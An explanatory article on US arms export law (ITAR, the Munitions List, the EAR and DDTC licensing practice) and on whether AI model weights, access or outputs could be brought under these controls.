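# The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US Munitions List, and whether AI could be placed under them

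## US arms export law and the AI terms needed to follow the debate

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US State Department's rules for exporting weapons, the technical knowledge behind them, and help in building or using them. They apply to whatever the department has put on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories ranging from firearms to spacecraft. Anyone who wants to ship a listed item abroad or explain to a foreign engineer how it works generally needs the department's approval first. Most of the list describes hardware, and people now disagree about whether artificial intelligence belongs on it.

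### Why a state licenses exports

An export control is a legal duty to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Most trade needs no such permission, but governments require it for things whose danger depends on who holds them. For example, an air-defence missile may help an ally deter a war, but may be used to shoot down an airliner if it is resold. Licensing lets officials examine the buyer, the destination and the stated use before the item leaves the country, which matters because goods can rarely be recovered after export and information cannot be recovered at all.

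The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 governs US arms exports. Its section 38, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 2778*, authorises the President to control these exports to promote world peace and to serve American security and foreign policy. Officials deciding on a licence must consider whether the export would contribute to an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism, make a conflict more likely to break out or escalate, or damage arms control agreements, but these factors do not include the exporter's lost sales.

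### Two systems and the line between them

Section 38 authorizes the President to designate which items count as arms. An executive order passes that power to the Secretary of State, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the resulting rules, according to Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, a 2026 copy of ITAR's opening part. The regulations call an item on the Munitions List, such as a ballistic missile, a "defense article."

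The Commerce Department runs the other main system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, but a "600 series" on the Commerce Control List also covers military equipment. UT Martin's *laws and governing agencies*, a short university guide, gives the Commerce Control List's headings, which include electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, and sensors and lasers. The best-known recent example of EAR controls is the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, which, according to the website PolicyRisk, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, which developers use to train large models.

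| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Department and office | State Department, DDTC | Commerce Department, BIS |
| List | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Example | Ballistic missile | Advanced AI chip |
| When an exporter needs a licence | For any listed item, unless an exemption applies | Only where a specific rule requires one |

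The last row matters most for AI. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. But an item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence. Goods that aren't on the Commerce list are labelled EAR99, and most of them ship freely. BIS can therefore add a requirement for one product or destination without restricting other trade. ITAR covers far fewer items, but exporting them generally requires permission.

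ITAR also takes precedence over the EAR, which exclude whatever the State Department exclusively controls. An exporter therefore checks the Munitions List first and turns to the Commerce rules only if the item is not there. If the exporter cannot tell whether the item is listed, DDTC decides through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction.

Under a note in ITAR's policy on designations, an item's intended use after export, civilian or military, is not by itself a factor in deciding whether ITAR governs it. Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, gives the example of night-vision goggles, originally developed for soldiers, which remain a munitions item even when a scientist borrows them to watch a laboratory reaction in the dark. By the same logic, ordinary office laptops do not become munitions when an army buys them, and a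 general-purpose AI model would not become a munition merely because soldiers use it.

The two systems also differ in how they treat products that combine controlled and uncontrolled parts. Under the EAR, a foreign-made product with controlled American components usually falls outside the rules if those components make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. BIS allows no such threshold for some sensitive items. ITAR's general rule contains no percentage. A defense article stays under State Department control after someone builds it into an unlisted product, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise. If an AI model were a defense article, it would generally remain controlled even after a foreign firm built it into accounting software.

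### Information as an export

Both systems cover more than physical goods. ITAR also controls technical data, which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, the government's online text of the rule, defines as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, such as blueprints and instructions. Software directly related to a defense article counts too. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, and information already in the public domain.

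Under the definitions that Stony Brook University reprints, an exporter can release technical data without sending anything, by discussing the data with a foreign person in a meeting or letting that person inspect a defense article in a way that reveals the data. Giving someone a password or decryption key that opens the data needs the same authorisation as giving them the data. ITAR separately controls defense services, which include training or helping a foreign person to design, produce or use a defense article. Someone who stores unclassified technical data abroad under strong end-to-end encryption has not exported the data, provided that nobody else gets the key and the data stay out of Russia and the countries under ITAR's arms embargoes.

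Under eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* and the immigration statutes it cites, a foreign person is an individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments. A deemed export is the release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. In an example from New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, an American who shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in the United States may need the same permission as for sending it to China.

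ITAR and the EAR have different rules for deciding which country an export goes to when a foreign person in the US is shown a controlled design. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, under ITAR it goes to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, while under the EAR it goes only to the most recent. For example, if an engineer born in Iran later became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa, showing this engineer a controlled design is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under ITAR.

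The EAR's deemed-export rule, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, applies to "technology" and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. An AI model fits this scheme poorly, for reasons covered in the next few definitions.

### Weights, access and outputs

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer writes a fairly short program that sets the function's general form, then trains it on enormous amounts of text and other data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the function produces useful answers. The weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's help or knowledge, and can also train it further, for example to remove refusals the developer built in.

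Model weights differ from source code because nobody writes them line by line or can read them the same way. They are not quite object code either, because their holder can readily adapt them to new purposes. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code, so if a regulator classed weights as technology, a foreign researcher at an American laboratory could need a licence to open the file.

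Most people who use AI have only API access, meaning they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.) Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can keep records, refuse some requests and close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer permanently gives up control over who has the weights, because it cannot recall copies already made.

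A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary two years later, so lawmakers have trouble specifying which models a rule covers. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes one official approach, a voluntary framework for AI developers that President Trump set up in 2026. US agencies are to devise a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, will use to judge whether a new model qualifies. A secret test may work for a voluntary scheme, but it would be hard to use for the Munitions List. The State Department publishes changes to the list in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and exporters must be able to tell from the wording whether they need a licence.

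"Exporting AI" describes at least three different acts. An American company might send the weights of a powerful model to a laboratory in Paris. It might keep the weights in Texas and sell API access to an engineer in Paris. Or that engineer might ask the model about missile guidance and receive an answer detailed enough to be technical data, whatever the model's own legal status.

A law can control a model's weights, its use or its outputs, and the choice determines what the law can restrict. Controls on the weights treat the model as an article, like a missile or a chip. They would stop the shipment to Paris but not the engineer's subscription, because the weights stay in Texas. To cover the subscription, a regulator would have to treat use of the model as a kind of service, and could then make the developer check who its customers are. Such a rule would not work for an open-weight model,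 which people run on their own machines with no company in between. Controls on outputs apply to what the model writes. They would cover the guidance answer and leave the millions of harmless ones alone, but somebody would have to recognise the dangerous answer, preferably before the user reads it.

Much of the disagreement about ITAR and AI arises because people are thinking of different acts. A licence requirement may seem natural to someone thinking of weights, since they are a file that can be stolen or shipped like other items on the Munitions List, but it looks like a proposal to license conversations to someone thinking of API access.

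### "Super intelligence" in official texts

In US government documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" (SI) can refer to any artificial intelligence, including systems as simple as spam filters. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). AI researchers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, but the order does not give the phrase that meaning. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order adopts the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

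The order covers official correspondence, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, so the wording of Acts of Congress stays the same. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that an internal cable at the State Department, which runs ITAR, extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but kept legal language unchanged. The Justice Department told its staff to use the term in court filings "when appropriate", according to Goudsward (2026) in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Usage is uneven, and Giella found both the old and new terms on the same agency web pages. When a quotation from a US agency uses "super intelligence", it ordinarily means AI of any kind.

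### The question and four answers to it

None of the Munitions List's 21 category headings mentions artificial intelligence. The question is whether ITAR nonetheless covers AI models, access to them or their outputs, and if not, whether the US government should extend it to cover them.

There are four views on how export law should apply to AI. The first is that ITAR already covers some AI, because its definitions of defense articles, technical data and defense services apply whether or not an AI model is involved. The second is that the government should add frontier models to the US Munitions List. The third is that the Commerce Department's dual-use rules fit these models better. Commerce used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of its models. The fourth is that export licensing, whether by the State Department or Commerce, is the wrong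 tool for AI.

People who hold these views disagree partly about law: how far the President's power to designate arms goes, and whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. They also disagree about facts, above all whether a licence requirement would deny rival states anything they could not build or get elsewhere, and how much it would harm American developers and allies.

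## What the Munitions List covers and how an item gets on or off it

The US Munitions List, in 22 CFR 121.1, describes the items ITAR controls, often specifying their weight, range or speed. An AI model comes under ITAR only if it fits one of those descriptions or officials add one that it fits.

### The 21 categories

| Categories | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, II, III | Firearms, larger guns, ammunition | Silencers |
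| IV, V, XV | Missiles, bombs and mines; explosives and propellants; spacecraft | Naval mines |
| VI, VII, VIII, XIX, XX | Warships, ground vehicles, aircraft, gas turbine engines, submersibles | Tanks |
| IX, X | Military training equipment, protective equipment | Missile launch trainers |
| XI, XII, XIII | Military electronics; fire control, lasers, imaging and guidance; materials and miscellaneous articles | Military code-breaking software |
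| XIV, XVI, XVIII | Chemical and biological agents, nuclear weapons articles, directed-energy weapons | The nerve agent tabun |
| XVII, XXI | Articles that no other category describes (XVII for classified ones) | Varies |

Some entries in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the government's online text as of July 2026, name a product or substance, such as the explosive RDX. Others set a threshold. For example, Category V covers any explosive that neither State nor Commerce lists elsewhere if its detonation wave travels faster than 8,700 metres a second. A newly invented compound can therefore be controlled before any official knows it exists.

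Other entries depend on who funded an item or whether it involves classified information. Category XI covers electronic equipment being developed with Defense Department money, unless the contract identifies the equipment as being for both civil and military use. Most categories also cover any part that is classified or is being developed with classified information.

A list of model numbers would have gaps whenever a manufacturer renamed or slightly modified a product, according to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an August 2025 rule that revised many entries. Much of the list therefore describes form, function and performance instead. AI developers release new versions every few months, so an entry naming a particular model would soon be out of date.

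A few entries cover software in its own right. Category XIII includes code-breaking software for military or intelligence use. Category XI includes software specially designed for intelligence work on radio and other electromagnetic signals. Category IX includes software that can simulate battle management or the effects of listed weapons.

### How a category is built

A category usually starts with finished products, which the regulations call end-items. Systems and parts come next, followed by the technical data and defense services directly related to all of these, according to eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*.

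Category VIII, on aircraft, follows this order. Paragraph (a) covers whole aircraft, including fighters such as the F-35. Paragraph (h) covers parts and systems, including parts specially designed for the F-35. Paragraph (i) covers technical data and defense services. A company therefore generally needs State Department approval to ship an F-35 part to a foreign customer, email the customer a drawing of it, or teach the customer's mechanics how to fit it.

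The closing paragraph covers the information needed to develop, produce or repair any hardware or software listed in the paragraphs above it, so it also applies to new entries. If the State Department listed an AI system, unpublished details of how to build that system would become technical data without further drafting.

Many entries carry an asterisk or the letters "MT". The asterisk designates "significant military equipment", which the regulations subject to special export controls because of its substantial military usefulness. "MT" means the item is also on the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement seven governments announced in 1987 to restrict missile exports.

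A part does not fall under ITAR merely because it goes into a weapon. Category VII covers tanks and certain named tank parts, such as turrets and reactive armour. Other parts made specially for tanks come under the Commerce Department's 600 series.

### The test for adding an item

eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* gives two grounds for designating an item that no entry yet describes. One is that the item matches the performance of something already on the list. The other is that it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". The wording differs in force: officials *may* designate an item on the ground of equivalent performance, but an item that provides a critical advantage *shall* be determined to be a defense article.

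The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* defines one part of this test, performance capability, as how effectively an item carries out its designated function, and the definition expressly covers software. The regulations leave the meaning of "critical" to official judgement. The Department of State's August 2025 rule added that weapons may also belong on the list because they have "an inherently military function". The interim version in January had applied that ground only to firearms.

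The State Department makes designations with the Defense Department's agreement. In the August 2025 rule, it wrote that it looks at an item's effect or utility and not at "its market prevalence or economic value". It had no useful estimate of how often anyone would export the newly listed items, and did not know how widely they were available around the world. The basic test does not mention whether foreigners already sell the same item, though an exporter might raise that as an objection.

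The purpose for which a company designed an item can matter a great deal to whether the Munitions List covers it, although the item's intended use after export does not settle the question by itself. Category XII, for example, covers certain laser-ranging systems "specially designed for a military end user". A system falls outside that entry if its developer knew that both military and civilian customers would use it, but a company that classifies its own product needs documents from the time of development to show this.

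Category XXI lets the State Department control an item before writing an entry for it. The item stays there until the department amends the appropriate category. The director of the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy decides whether to place an article in Category XXI, whether to control its parts too, and whether exporters may use particular licensing exemptions for it. In judging whether an article has the necessary critical advantage, officials consider its function, its performance, and the controls other nations impose on such items. Category XXI would probably be the quickest way to bring an AI model under ITAR, if the statute allows it.

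The department also does not have to consult the public before it changes the list. It treats these changes as a military or foreign affairs function, which exempts them from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. It did ask for comments on its January 2025 rule, but the August version also contained changes it had not proposed, including one to the entry on ammunition.

### "Specially designed", worked through on one valve

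Many entries cover a part only if it is "specially designed" for a listed item. The long legal definition of that phrase first includes a broad class of parts and then excludes some of them. Suppose an American company makes a hydraulic valve for the F-35.

The company first checks the entry, Category VIII(h)(1), which covers parts specially designed for certain advanced aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35. The entry excludes parts also used in an aircraft it doesn't name that is or was in production. It doesn't name the F-16, so if the F-16 uses the same valve, the valve falls outside the entry. If only the F-22 and F-35 use the valve, the company moves on to the definition of "specially designed".

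The eCFR's *Specially designed* covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a Munitions List entry controls. It also covers any part for use in or with a defense article. A valve made for the F-35 meets the second description because the F-35 is a defense article.

The company then checks five releases, any one of which would be enough:

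1. DDTC has already determined that the valve belongs under the Commerce Department's rules.
2. The item is a simple part such as a screw, washer, spring or wire. A valve is not, though the bolts that hold it in place are.
3. The valve has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in an unlisted product that is or was in production, such as a civil airliner. "Equivalent" means that the maker changed its form only to make it fit.
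4. The company developed the valve knowing that it would go into both listed and unlisted products.
5. The company developed it as a general-purpose valve, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

The fourth and fifth releases require documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. A company that designed its valve for general use but kept no records cannot rely on either release. Knowledge includes awareness that a use was highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoided finding out.

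The valve stays under ITAR unless a release applies. If one does, the company checks the rest of the Munitions List, then the Commerce Control List, which also uses the term "specially designed." An exporter may have to apply a "specially designed" test once under ITAR and twice more under the Commerce rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs*.

A part made for an advanced American jet could previously leave the entry once a new foreign fighter used it too. In December 2023 the State Department temporarily amended the list to keep control of parts used in the KF-21, a South Korean fighter. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the interim rule of that January, made a broader version permanent, so later use in an advanced foreign military aircraft no longer removes such a part from the entry. The department argued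 that this would also help American suppliers, who could reuse existing parts in allies' aircraft without redesigning them.

The definition of "specially designed" covers software as well as parts. A developer with the right records could use its fifth release for a general-purpose program, but only if the entry in question contains the words "specially designed".

### Asking the State Department to decide

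A company makes a commodity jurisdiction request by sending DDTC a form that describes the item, along with specifications, brochures and a history of its design, development and use. The company does not have to register as an arms manufacturer or exporter first. DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce departments and considers the item's form, fit, function and performance.

DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days but has no deadline for its final answer. After 45 days the applicant may ask for faster treatment. An applicant can appeal the result within the State Department, first to the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to decide, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs.

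The Commerce Department can tell a company where an item would fall on Commerce's own list, but the company cannot cite that classification as proof that the item is outside ITAR. Even a favourable ruling from DDTC may not last, since a later ruling or an amendment to the Munitions List can override it. An AI company that obtained a ruling for one of its models would still have to watch for changes.

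### Leaving the list

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to review the list periodically and decide which items no longer belong on it. A 2024 defence law also requires periodic review. The State Department draws on public comments, other agencies, the questions exporters send it and its own monitoring of technology. Companies may also file a commodity jurisdiction request asking it to reconsider a listed item.

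The department must notify Congress at least 30 days before it removes any item from the list. This requirement can delay removals, but it doesn't apply to additions.

Many items left the list in a reform that began in 2013. The President had determined that a range of military items no longer needed State Department control, and Commerce created the 600 series for them. Commerce wrote ten new classifications for the first group, which included aircraft, gas turbine engines and their parts, software and technology. The State Department's matching rule took effect on 15 October 2013. Military electronics followed when the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) revised Category XI. The two departments also adopted a largely common definition of "specially designed", because different definitions could have left a part under both systems or neither.

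The results are still visible in the current list. Category VIII covers bombers, fighters and attack helicopters, but leaves to Commerce any military aircraft it does not describe, including unarmed models built before 1956 and not modified since. Category VII treats ground vehicles the same way. Most of these items moved from one licensing system to another rather than becoming free to export.

### The 2025 revision

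The rule in force since 15 September 2025 added some items to the list and removed others. Its best-documented addition is a class of large underwater drones. Category XX now covers uncrewed, untethered vessels with a gross weight above 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kilograms) that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

The Department of State chose 3,000 pounds because it judged that to be the smallest size at which such a vessel could carry significant weapons, such as torpedoes or naval mines. It based the figure partly on how it expected the technology to develop. It chose 24 hours because the information that militaries use to direct uncrewed systems typically becomes outdated in that time. A vessel moving at about three knots covers roughly 70 nautical miles in a day. The time limit also excludes many civilian vehicles that people steer remotely.

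Several commenters objected that companies and scientists already used such vessels for oceanography and in the oil and gas industry. Three cited examples, including models of the HUGIN, made by the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The department accepted that some of these vessels had civil uses but kept the entry because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon or surveillance platform.

It did, however, create a licence exemption for vessels up to 8,000 pounds. The vessels remain defense articles, but an American company no longer needs a separate licence to take one abroad temporarily for scientific research, resource exploration, civil infrastructure work or search and rescue, as long as no foreign person gains ownership or control of it. A similar exemption could make a listing of AI models less restrictive, though it would be harder to write for a product with millions of users.

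The revision also added uncrewed underwater vessels of any size that can scuttle or destroy themselves to prevent capture. It added military exoskeletons being developed with Defense Department funding, nerve agents newly covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and parts for new aircraft such as the F-47 fighter.

The removals included certain antennas that protect satellite navigation from jamming. Some have several elements and adjust their reception to favour the wanted signal and suppress interference. The Department of State concluded in January 2025 that these antennas no longer gave a critical military advantage, since civilians increasingly used them to keep GPS working. It added that they were under no multilateral controls and that other countries producing them did not treat them as munitions.

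It also narrowed the entries for other antennas. One had covered antennas that could switch beams in under 50 milliseconds, and the limit is now one millisecond. By August the department had noticed that a separate, broadly worded entry on counter-jamming equipment might undo part of the change, so it amended that entry too. Some anti-jam systems for satellite navigation remain in Category XII because the department still considers them critical.

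Lead-free birdshot was also removed from the list, where it had fallen under an entry for projectiles with tungsten or steel cores. Commerce classifies it as EAR99, so most exports need no licence.

The underwater vessels and the antennas both had civilian users and foreign manufacturers, yet the department added the vessels to the list and removed the antennas. It based each decision on its own judgement of whether the item still gave a critical military advantage. It cited civilian use and the absence of foreign controls as reasons to remove the antennas, but held that civilian use of the vessels did not outweigh the military risk. An AI model's popularity or the existence of a foreign competitor might help someone argue against listing it, but they could not rely on either.

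The July 2026 text of the list still contains the 2025 changes to aircraft, exoskeletons and anti-jam equipment. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased controls on certain civil drones, but it changed the Commerce Department's regulations, not the Munitions List.

### Entries that already describe autonomy

Several entries cover machines that perceive, decide or act without a person. The clearest, in Category VIII, covers flight control systems for drones with "swarming capability". According to eCFR, this means drones that "operate autonomously (without human input) to interact with each other" to avoid collisions and fly in formation while adapting to changing conditions. Unarmed drones can meet this description, and if the drones carry weapons, coordinating their targeting also counts.

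The same category covers "threat-adaptive" flight controls, which change an aircraft's course without pilot input to reduce the risk from hostile threats. Category XI covers systems that let autonomous underwater vehicles find and engage targets together. Category VII covers kits that convert listed ground vehicles to run without a driver.

Category VI covers control systems for uncrewed ships that have the "on-board, autonomous perception and decision-making" needed to avoid hazards and obey navigation rules. The category heading refers to warships and special naval equipment, but the entry does not mention weapons or a naval customer, so a company building control software for a self-steering cargo ship would have good reason to file a commodity jurisdiction request.

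Other entries deal with recognising targets, which engineers now often do with machine learning. Category XII covers imaging systems that combine several wavelengths and automatically classify or identify military or intelligence targets. Category XI covers high-resolution radar that can distinguish a tank from a car by their structure, and networks of ground sensors that detect, track and classify targets automatically.

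Only one of these entries, the one on vehicle conversion kits, contains the words "specially designed". The others depend on what the system can do, so a developer cannot avoid them by showing that it built the system for general use. How the system was built doesn't matter either, so a swarm controller meets the description whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained a neural network to produce the same behaviour.

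The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in Categories I to XII, which include all these entries, or in the text that the 2025 revision added. Each entry on autonomy describes a capability of a particular kind of equipment, such as a drone's flight controls, a ship's navigation system or a military sensor. None describes a general-purpose model that can write software, answer questions and, with suitable engineering, help steer a drone.

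## How ITAR licensing works in practice and why it is strict

A small American software company selling to a close ally has to deal with nearly every part of the ITAR system. Suppose the company has 40 employees in Ohio and writes software that lets military drones fly in formation without human input. Category VIII lists flight controls of this kind, and ITAR treats software directly related to them as technical data. One of the company's engineers is a Brazilian citizen on a temporary work visa. The South Korean government wants the software for drones that a Korean manufacturer is building, and wants the company to train the manufacturer's staff to install it.

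### Registering the company and licensing its engineer

The company must register with DDTC before it applies for any licence. A manufacturer of listed hardware has to register even if it sells only to American customers, as the Export Compliance Training Institute explains. ITAR exempts a business that only produces unclassified technical data, so a software company may register later than an engine maker, but it must still register once it wants to export. Registration lasts a year. The company has to request renewal 30 to 60 days before it expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 briefing for Congress, *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

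A new registrant pays $3,000 a year, according to *Registration fees*, CustomsMobile's February 2026 copy of the rule. A renewing company pays the same if DDTC approved none of its applications during the previous year's counting period. Otherwise the fee is $4,000, which covers up to five approvals, and each further approval adds $1,100. A company with 12 approvals would pay $11,700. These rates took effect in January 2025 and were the first increase since 2008 (Stagg, Friedman and McAllister, 2024, *State Department Finalizes ITAR Registration Fee Increases*).

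Letting the Brazilian engineer read the source code in Ohio is an export to Brazil, so the company needs a licence before she can work on it. DDTC usually authorises this kind of employment with a DSP-5, the form that also covers permanent exports. The company's application describes the job and the data she will use, and normally includes a technology control plan stating which files and rooms she may use. Until DDTC approves the licence, the company must keep the code away from her, including in shared folders and design meetings. If she becomes a lawful permanent resident, she is no longer a foreign person and the company no longer needs the licence.

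### Licences for products, agreements for know-how

The company would use another DSP-5 to deliver the software to South Korea. To take a listed flight controller to Seoul for a demonstration and bring it home, it would apply on a DSP-73, the form for temporary exports. A DSP-61 covers items entering the United States temporarily, and a DSP-85 covers classified items.

Training the Korean manufacturer's staff is a defense service and needs a different kind of approval. The company would propose a technical assistance agreement, which would let it help the foreign parties and share technical data with them for a set term. Producing the flight controllers in Korea would require a manufacturing license agreement, which often also transfers production know-how. Another type of agreement covers warehouses abroad from which a company distributes unclassified defense articles.

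DDTC approves agreements for up to ten years and can extend them by amendment. This suits long projects, because engineers on both sides can exchange the data the agreement describes without applying again for each drawing. But any defense article shipped in support of the agreement still needs its own licence. An AI company that sold a listed model and sent engineers to adapt it might need both a licence for the model and an agreement for the engineers' help.

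If the company hires an agent in Seoul to arrange the sale, the agent's work may count as brokering, which can require separate approval even if the agent never handles the goods. For sales of $500,000 or more to foreign armed forces, the applicant must also report certain political contributions, fees and commissions. Exporters file these reports with each application, which often results in estimated figures and duplicate filings, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). In July 2026, the State Department proposed reducing this paperwork.

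### Review, conditions and notice to Congress

The company files its application through DDTC's online portal. DDTC checks that the applicant is eligible and that the application is complete. It then asks the State Department's regional and specialist bureaus whether the sale fits US foreign policy. It may also refer the case to the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Defense Department office that assesses what a buyer could learn from the technology and how a transfer might affect US security. Officials may check the Korean buyer and manufacturer before they decide.

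The Congressional Research Service lists four possible outcomes:

- DDTC approves the application.
- DDTC approves it with conditions, which officials call provisos.
- DDTC returns it without action because it has a fault that the applicant can correct.
- DDTC denies it on policy, national security or legal grounds.

A condition might let the company deliver the compiled program but not the source code, or limit the training it provides to installation and repair. The company would then have to control what its staff tell the Koreans throughout the project. Such conditions could matter a great deal for AI, since a regulator might approve API access to a model but forbid the developer to hand over its weights.

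Large sales also require notice to Congress, and the State Department cannot issue the licence until the review period ends. In 2025 the general threshold for South Korea and NATO members was $100 million, or $25 million for weapons legally classed as major defense equipment. For most other buyers, the thresholds were $50 million and $14 million. Congress has 15 days to review a sale to South Korea or a NATO member and 30 days for most others. It can block a sale by joint resolution, though the President may veto the resolution.

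The Congressional Research Service notes that officials typically do not make these notifications public, to protect commercially sensitive information. The government does publish some of them later. The State Department's *Notifications to the Congress of Proposed Commercial Export Licenses* (February 2026) contains 49 notification letters.

Once the licence arrives, the company must follow its conditions and file export information with the government before it sends anything. The licence lasts four years, or until the company has delivered the authorised quantity or value. The company must keep its records for five years after the licence expires. If DDTC issued a licence in January 2027 and it ran the full four years, the company would need to keep its records until January 2036.

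Officials also check on foreign buyers under a programme called Blue Lantern, and US embassy staff usually make the visits after delivery. They may inspect storage, review documents and ask where an item has gone. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the most common cause of an unfavourable finding was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32 the year before, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Officials could not confirm the order or receipt of goods in 20 cases, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. DDTC may respond by denying applications, adding a party to its watch list or referring the case for enforcement.

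Such checks work better for missiles stored under guard than for computer files, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot tell from one copy of a file how many others exist.

### How many licences, and how fast

The State Department ruled on about 25,000 ITAR licence applications worth about $200 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026), a news agency report on the department's November announcement. The Congressional Research Service puts commercial authorisations in fiscal 2025 at $226.8 billion, 13 per cent more than the year before. These figures describe licensing decisions, and companies may deliver less than a licence allows.

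Before the 2025 fee increase, the Export Compliance Training Institute cited State Department figures of about 38,000 applications a year from roughly 14,000 registered businesses. The later figure of 25,000 may cover a different set of cases, so the lower number does not show that demand has fallen.

DDTC took an average of 39 days to process applications involving South Korea over the three years before September 2025, compared with 43 days overall, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It denied only three of the South Korean applications. Almost all of the 28 per cent that it did not approve were returned without action, because they were incomplete or the agency needed more information. A US official said the three denials were due to plans to send the items on to another country, not to concern about exports to South Korea itself.

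These averages are about twice the monthly figures of 17 to 20 days listed for the early 2010s in an old table on DDTC's website. The two periods are hard to compare because the reforms that began in 2013 moved many less sensitive items to Commerce, which probably left DDTC with a larger share of difficult cases.

Commerce licences are not necessarily quicker. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, 56 per cent of technology exporters reported average reviews of more than 180 days, against a benchmark of 90 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, nearly all of them large, and the survey could not separate exports to allies from exports to countries of concern. These limits make it unsafe to conclude that ITAR is the faster system. ITAR's reputation for strictness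 comes mainly from how many transactions need approval, not from long queues or frequent refusals.

The State Department now aims to decide licence applications within 60 days and plans to reduce that to 50 "where practicable", IANS reports. It also plans a presumption of approval for some applications without administrative faults. An application would not succeed automatically if officials missed the deadline. A wait of six or seven weeks may be tolerable for the Ohio company, since governments often take years to buy a drone. The same wait would be a much bigger problem for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months, unless its licence covered later versions.

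### Why ITAR is stricter than the Commerce rules

Under ITAR, the Ohio company would need a licence to send its software to Canada, Germany or Japan as well as South Korea, unless an exemption applied. Under the EAR, by contrast, BIS gives each item on its list one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. BIS's *Control Policy* explains these reasons. Most of them appear on a chart of countries, where an exporter checks the item's reasons against the destination, so a product may need a licence for India but not for Britain. BIS can also send one company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for a named export without changing the rules for anyone else.

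ITAR has no minimum-content threshold, so a single listed part can make a whole product subject to its controls. Exporters call this the "see-through rule". In 2006 Boeing paid $15 million to settle State Department charges that it had exported civilian airliners containing a small motion sensor, the QRS-11, without the required licences. The sensor was inexpensive, but it was on the Munitions List at the time because it also helped to guide a missile, so airliners worth tens of millions of dollars needed munitions approval.

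The State Department sometimes relaxes this rule for particular products. In August 2026 it issued an interim rule removing from the list certain aircraft modified to carry survivability equipment, such as systems that warn of approaching missiles or divert them. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) explains that the equipment itself and directly related technical data and services remain under ITAR. Some movements of the equipment between foreign countries no longer count as controlled transfers if it stays secured inside the aircraft and first left the United States under an ITAR licence. The change makes it easier to fly the aircraft between countries, but does not let its owner remove the equipment and sell it.

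ITAR control continues after the first sale. If South Korea later wanted to give the drones to Poland, it would need State Department approval for the American software inside them. It would also need approval to transfer the software to another user in Korea or to use it for a purpose the licence did not cover. For significant military equipment, the foreign parties normally sign a certificate promising not to transfer it without permission. Under the EAR, a later transfer needs a licence only if the item requires one for its new destination, user or purpose.

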